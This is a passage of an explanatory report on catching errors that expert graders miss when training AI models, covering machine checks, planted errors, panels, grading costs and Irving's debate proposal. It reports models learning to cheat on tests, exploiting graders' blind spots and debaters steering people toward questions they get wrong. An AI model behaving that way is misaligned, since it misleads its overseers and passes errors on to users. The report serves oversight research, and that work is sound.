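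Experts should test the specification as well as read it. For a program, they can write a deliberately incomplete solution and see whether it passes. For a theorem, they can try a few concrete cases. For example, putting *p* = 11 and *q* = 7 into the faulty twin prime statement gives 0, where an ordinary calculation gives 16. They should also confirm that at least one example satisfies all of the theorem's assumptions, because anything follows from contradictory assumptions.

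If there are too many statements to review, experts should start with those the model has proved, since accidentally easy statements are more likely to be among them. They should look most closely at very short proofs of supposedly hard theorems.

### Which fields have usable checks

Most fields have something that a computer can check, but often it is not the part that matters most.

| Field | What a computer can check | What still needs an expert |
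|---|---|---|
| Programming | Results and speed on chosen inputs | Choice of inputs, readability, fit with the rest of the project |
| Mathematics | Numerical answers, every step of a formal proof | Whether the formal statement is right, whether the result is interesting |
| Data analysis | Whether the code reproduces the reported figures | Whether the method answers the question |
| Medicine | Dose calculations, whether a cited study exists | Whether the advice suits the patient |
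| Law | Whether a quotation matches its source | How a court would probably apply it |
| AI safety research | Whether an experiment runs and gives the same result again | What the result implies about a released model |

In the last four fields, automatic checks can remove some errors but can't determine the whole reward. Rubrics partly make up for this, though a grader still has to judge whether an answer meets each criterion. In mathematics, splitting a proof into blocks avoids full formalization but relies on a model to check each block.

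### Neglecting what no test measures

Training a model only on checkable work may make it worse at other work, or at least improve its other work much less. The same can happen within a single task. Suppose one style of programming passes the tests 90% of the time and produces readable code half the time, while another passes 85% of the time and produces readable code 95% of the time. A reward based only on tests favors the first style, even though, if readability and passing are independent, only 45% of its programs are both readable and pass, compared with about 81% of the second's.

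The code from Wen and colleagues' programming model became harder to read during training. But code quality doesn't always fall as test performance improves. The maintainers in METR's study found Claude Sonnet 4.5's code better written than Claude Opus 4's, although the study doesn't show how Anthropic trained either model.

Models may also carry habits from checkable tasks into other work, including cheating as well as careful reasoning. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. AISI considers successful cheating especially dangerous in fields such as AI safety research, where it is hard to tell whether a task has succeeded. A model that cheats on its programming tests could therefore do the most harm in work that no test covers.

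Tests and proof checkers are still worth using despite these risks, because they catch many errors that experts miss. But the risks are a reason to keep some tasks they can't check in training, have experts grade those tasks, and measure performance on them at every checkpoint. If test scores keep rising while experts' ratings on those tasks fall, the developer should give the tasks more weight or stop training.

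## Combining the defenses within a budget

No single defense catches every kind of error, and few developers can afford to use all of them on every answer. A sensible order of work runs the cheap checks on everything and saves expert time for the errors they leave:

1. Let a computer check whatever it can.
2. Plant errors in the answers that pass, to learn which kinds the experts miss.
3. Spend panels and long checks on those kinds.
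4. Keep some experts out of training and use them only for testing.
5. If no defense catches a task's errors, keep the task out of training.

### Why this order

Once a test is written, running it uses almost none of the budget, and experts no longer have to look for the faults it finds. This step has failed if the reference check keeps finding wrong answers among those that passed, or if test scores rise while experts' ratings of the same work fall. Formal proofs need particular care. The formal theorem may be the wrong one, and *AIProver* (2026) points out that code that Lean accepts may also quietly repair a flawed step in the written proof. The theorem is then true, but a model that gets credit for the written proof learns from a bad argument.

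Experts should look at the formal statements early. Four days after OpenAI released its results in October, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Definitions need checking too. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes Theo, a system built to translate research papers into Lean. Theo tests each new definition by trying to prove several well-known facts about it. If the proofs fail, the definition is probably wrong or awkward to use, and Theo tries another.

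Planting errors comes next because the average false acceptance rate doesn't show which kinds of error graders miss, and a developer needs to know that before paying for expensive defenses. The planters should use answers that have passed the machine checks, or they will measure how well graders catch errors that the checks already remove. If graders catch most of the planted errors but few of the errors that a trained copy of the model makes, the planted errors don't represent the model's own, and the developer will spend the rest of the budget on the wrong defenses.

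Panels and long checks take much less expert time when graders know where to look. In the four-kind example, an expert grades a model whose wrong answers contain plain, specialist, slow-to-check or shared-blind-spot errors. After one round of training, the expert approves about 832 of every 1,000 answers, and about 33 of those contain slow-to-check errors. Suppose a three-hour check catches two thirds of these errors. Checking all 832 answers takes about 2,500 hours, or 115 hours for each error caught. If planting errors shows that nearly all slow-to-check errors are in answers with long calculations, and a fifth of the approved answers have one, checking only those answers takes about 23 hours per error caught.

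If experts pass the targeted kind of error just as often in the next trained model's outputs, the extra spending did not help. Most likely, either the panel members all miss the same errors or they wouldn't recognize this kind of error however long they looked.

Some experts have to stay out of training because a model learns what its training graders miss, which makes those graders' approval weak evidence. The held-back experts should use the same instructions and grading form as the others. Mahmoud and colleagues gave their AI panel the same prompts, rubrics and scoring formula as the training grader, so any gap between the two scores had to come from the graders.

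This protection wears off if the developer revises the grading whenever the held-back experts object, because the model is then indirectly trained against them. If those experts approve more answers at each checkpoint but the reference score doesn't rise, the developer should stop training, as it would with any grader, and recruit new testers, preferably with a different background.

### What the defenses do after selection

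After one round of selection, the expert in the four-kind example passes 53% of the model's wrong answers. Suppose the developer now considers three additions:

- Three specialists read each answer, and any of them can veto it. They miss plain and specialist errors independently, so the pass rate for specialist errors falls from 40% to 0.4³, or 6.4%. But they skip the same long calculations and have the same blind spots, so the pass rates for slow-to-check and shared-blind-spot errors don't change.
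- Longer checks cut the pass rate for slow-to-check errors from 60% to 20%.
- A machine check catches 80% of the shared-blind-spot errors that would otherwise pass, which cuts their pass rate from 95% to 19%.

The table shows the false acceptance rate when the developer adds each defense, and again after one more round of selection and training with that defense in place. The last two columns also refer to the model after that round, and assume that the grading always rejects 10% of correct answers. With a veto, that would require someone to review the objections.

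| Added defense | False acceptance now | After another round | Gap closed | Wrong answers approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 69% | – | 81 |
| Three-specialist veto | 42% | 76% | −10% | 72 |
| Longer checks | 41% | 66% | 4% | 62 |
| Veto and longer checks | 30% | 75% | −8% | 52 |
| Machine check | 35% | 47% | 33% | 37 |
| All three | 12% | 18% | 75% | 5 |

The machine check alone does more good than the veto and longer checks together, even though those two at first bring the rate down further, to 30% instead of 35%. About three quarters of the wrong answers that get past the veto and longer checks are errors in shared blind spots. The next model reproduces those errors, and the rate jumps to 75%, higher than if the developer had added nothing. They still reduce the number of wrong answers that reach users.

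The highest pass rate among the remaining kinds of error matters more than the average, because repeated selection pushes the average toward it. With only the veto and longer checks, the false acceptance rate will keep climbing toward 95%. With all three defenses, it can't exceed 20%, the pass rate for slow-to-check errors, which now pass most often. A developer who can afford one more defense should therefore target the kind of error with the highest pass rate, even if that kind is still rare.

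The 18% rate holds only if the machine check again catches 80% of the shared-blind-spot errors in the next round, which new tests might do. If the tests stay the same, every error they missed once would pass again, and the rate would reach 45% after another round and keep rising. Writing new tests for each round is therefore probably worthwhile.

### What expert grading costs

Careful review by professionals costs about a quarter as much as doing the work. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals in 44 occupations compared AI and human work on 220 tasks. An expert grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at the median wage for the occupation. Doing the task took 404 minutes, worth $361. Both dollar figures are probably too low, because the experts were more experienced than the median worker.

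Each model produced three answers per task, and three people graded each answer, for 1,980 comparisons per model. At 109 minutes per comparison, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost $170,000, though later gradings of the same task are probably quicker than the first.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses these figures to show how much review limits the time AI can save. If an expert reviews every answer, the work can go at most 3.7 times faster than an expert working alone, even if the model answers instantly. The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error, and nobody measured how many they missed.

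Some of those errors matter much more than others. Other experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a human and rated about 3% of the failures catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. A developer may want to check at length for a kind of error that does great harm, even if experts already catch it fairly often.

Quicker grading may be enough while the errors are obvious. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of AI agents on freelance projects, asked evaluators to spend at most 20 minutes comparing an agent's work with a human's. Most finished sooner because the agents' work often had glaring errors. The paper predicted that grading would take longer as the work improved, so a budget based on current grading times may be too small for later models.

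Rubrics spread the cost of expert time over many answers. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours writing 3,108 rubrics, or about $29.50 per rubric at $100 an hour. If a model attempts each case 1,000 times during training, that is three cents per attempt, plus the cost of the AI grader that applies the rubric. Rubrics written by AI cost two cents each, and in the study's later experiments using them did not reduce agreement on how to rank the systems. But two rubrics can rank systems the same way and both omit the same important criterion.

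Rare errors are expensive to find. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) paid mathematics PhD students $26 for each review of a problem statement. About 138 reviews turned up five defects that could mislead or block a specialist, so each defect cost roughly $720 to find.

AI can now write mathematical proofs for far less than it costs to have people check them. Running OpenAI's model on ten problems cost $117 in First Proof's June round, and running its successor on ten cost $36 in October. If the 30 reviewers each worked eight hours on both days in October, they spent an average of 96 hours on each of the five systems, which would cost $9,600 at $100 an hour.

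Formal proofs can take over some of this checking. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues used Theo to formalize the main theorems of seven papers, at $438 to $4,527 per paper at list prices. They paid about $1,200 in total because they used a flat-rate subscription. At $100 an hour, a referee who spends ten hours on a paper costs $1,000 and doesn't check every step. In one published paper, Theo found a counterexample to a lemma that the proof relied on, and experts confirmed the gap, although the theorem may still be true. People still had to check the formal statements, and five of the seven proofs relied on one to three assumed results.

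Costs vary widely with the size of the job:

- *EconCSLib* (2026) estimates that formalizing one paper uses about a week's quota on a $200-a-month plan. It also warns that AI agents can't do trustworthy verification without extra safeguards.
- Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, used 30,000 AI agents to formalize a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages in a week. They estimate that this cost no more than the salaries of a human team.
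- In October, *AIProver* reported that Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem had taken eleven days and six billion output tokens.

AI judges are cheap enough to read every answer. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports that 270 reviews of code changes cost $23.30 with Claude Opus and $1.23 with Claude Haiku, not counting the computers that ran the code. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026), three inexpensive models together graded competition proofs about as well as leading models that cost 4 to 100 times as much. When all three had to approve a proof, human graders had also passed 85.5% of the approved proofs, so about one approval in seven was wrong. The judges made these errors even with a correct proof and a rubric to compare with, which they would not have for new research problems.

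### Keeping tasks out of training

Filtering a model's answers by expert verdicts makes the model more accurate only if the experts approve a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. Suppose half of a model's answers to one type of question are wrong, and all the errors are in shared blind spots. If the experts approve 90% of the correct answers and 95% of the wrong ones, they will approve 450 correct answers and 475 wrong ones out of 1,000. A model that reproduces the approved answers will be wrong 51% of the time, up from 50%, so the developer will have paid for expert review that made the model slightly worse.

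Even if the expert passed only 80% of the wrong answers, the error rate would still be 47%. That small reduction may not be worthwhile if people rely on the expert's approval to decide what is safe to use.

If developers keep such a task out of training, no verdict on it affects the model. The model can still do the task, and experts can still review its work. They will miss errors, but training won't favor those errors. Developers should also withhold from training any task for which they can't establish a reference check. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organizers of First Proof found some AI solutions from their first round nearly impossible to vet.

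Withholding has failed if graders start passing more wrong answers on the withheld tasks. A model that learns a persuasive style elsewhere in training may use it on these tasks too. To detect this, the developer needs at least a few similar tasks with known answers.

The model still has to get better at these tasks. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two alternatives to training on human approval. One is to train on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. For example, a model could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it might then design better ones. But people can't tell whether the skill carried over if they can't judge the new tests.

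The other is scalable oversight, which means helping people judge work they couldn't judge unaided, often by splitting it into smaller questions. Some of those questions will still be hard to judge, and someone has to combine the answers. For example, if ten papers all rest on the same unnoticed assumption, counting them as ten independent pieces of evidence leads to false confidence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing scalable oversight methods on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and checking the results against the experts' verdicts.

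### Errors that nobody can locate

Sometimes developers know that experts make mistakes but cannot find out where. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes accepting only conclusions that would still hold despite a limited number of mistakes, wherever those mistakes occur.

The proposal builds on debate, a form of scalable oversight in which one AI system, Alice, argues that a claim is true and another, Bob, tries to refute it. The claim depends on many smaller questions, and asking people all of them would cost too much, so the debate narrows them to a few.

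Irving assumes that people answer at most a fraction *ε* of questions wrongly, where the questions come from some distribution *μ*. Bob may choose a set of questions and replace people's answers to them with anything he likes. If *R*(*x*) is 1 for the questions in his set and 0 for all others, the set must satisfy

Pr(*R*(*x*) = 1) ≤ *ε*, for *x* drawn from *μ*

If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins only if she has an argument that holds up whichever set of questions Bob chooses. This guards against human error because Bob could choose exactly the questions that people get wrong and supply the right answers, so an argument that relied on those mistakes would fail.

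The requirement is very strict. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and *ε* is 1%, so Bob can overturn 100 answers. If Alice has five separate arguments for her claim, each resting on a different answer, Bob can defeat them all. She would need at least 101 such arguments.

It is also hard to put into practice, because a list of Bob's choices for every question would be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Sampling questions from *μ* shows whether Cliff overturns too many. However, Cliff would have to work out much of his strategy before the debate begins. Irving is also unsure how much of the guarantee survives if the debaters have limited ability, as real models do.

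Developers also have to decide whether *μ* should describe the questions people normally answer or the ones trained debaters end up asking them. If people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, debaters might learn to ask strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%, and people would then be wrong most of the time. The four-kind example has the same problem, since the expert passes 20% of the original model's wrong answers but 53% of the trained model's. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they still have to assume how often people get those questions wrong.

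In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose *ε*. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the questions that matter have no true answers to compare with. Wei Dai also doubted that many claims have arguments robust enough to pass. He imagined replacing the human experts with an oracle that always correctly reports whether a computer program will eventually stop. Suppose the debate is about one program, and Alice needs the oracle to settle the question. The oracle's answers about that program and any related ones are a tiny fraction of its answers about all programs, so Bob could overturn every answer that would help her. This assumes that Bob chooses his set after hearing the question, as he does in the version with Cliff.

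Irving replied that spending more, for example on larger teams with more expertise and time, can sometimes produce more accurate answers. If *μ* is also known, which he admits is hard, comparing these answers with the ordinary ones gives some idea of *ε*. Otherwise, developers could raise *ε* until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. He conceded that this "isn't amazing" and did not answer the oracle example.

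The larger team is effectively a reference check, so it would still miss errors in its own blind spots. Developers can raise *ε* only as far as useful work allows, and that may not give enough protection. For example, if people are wrong on 3% of questions and progress stops once *ε* passes 1%, the protocol could still accept false conclusions. The protocol is still a theoretical proposal, and no experiment has shown how many useful claims would pass.

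Developers can use the same idea on a much smaller scale by listing the expert judgments that a conclusion depends on, reversing each one in turn, and checking whether the conclusion still holds. If reversing a judgment would change the conclusion, that judgment should be among the first to get a long check.
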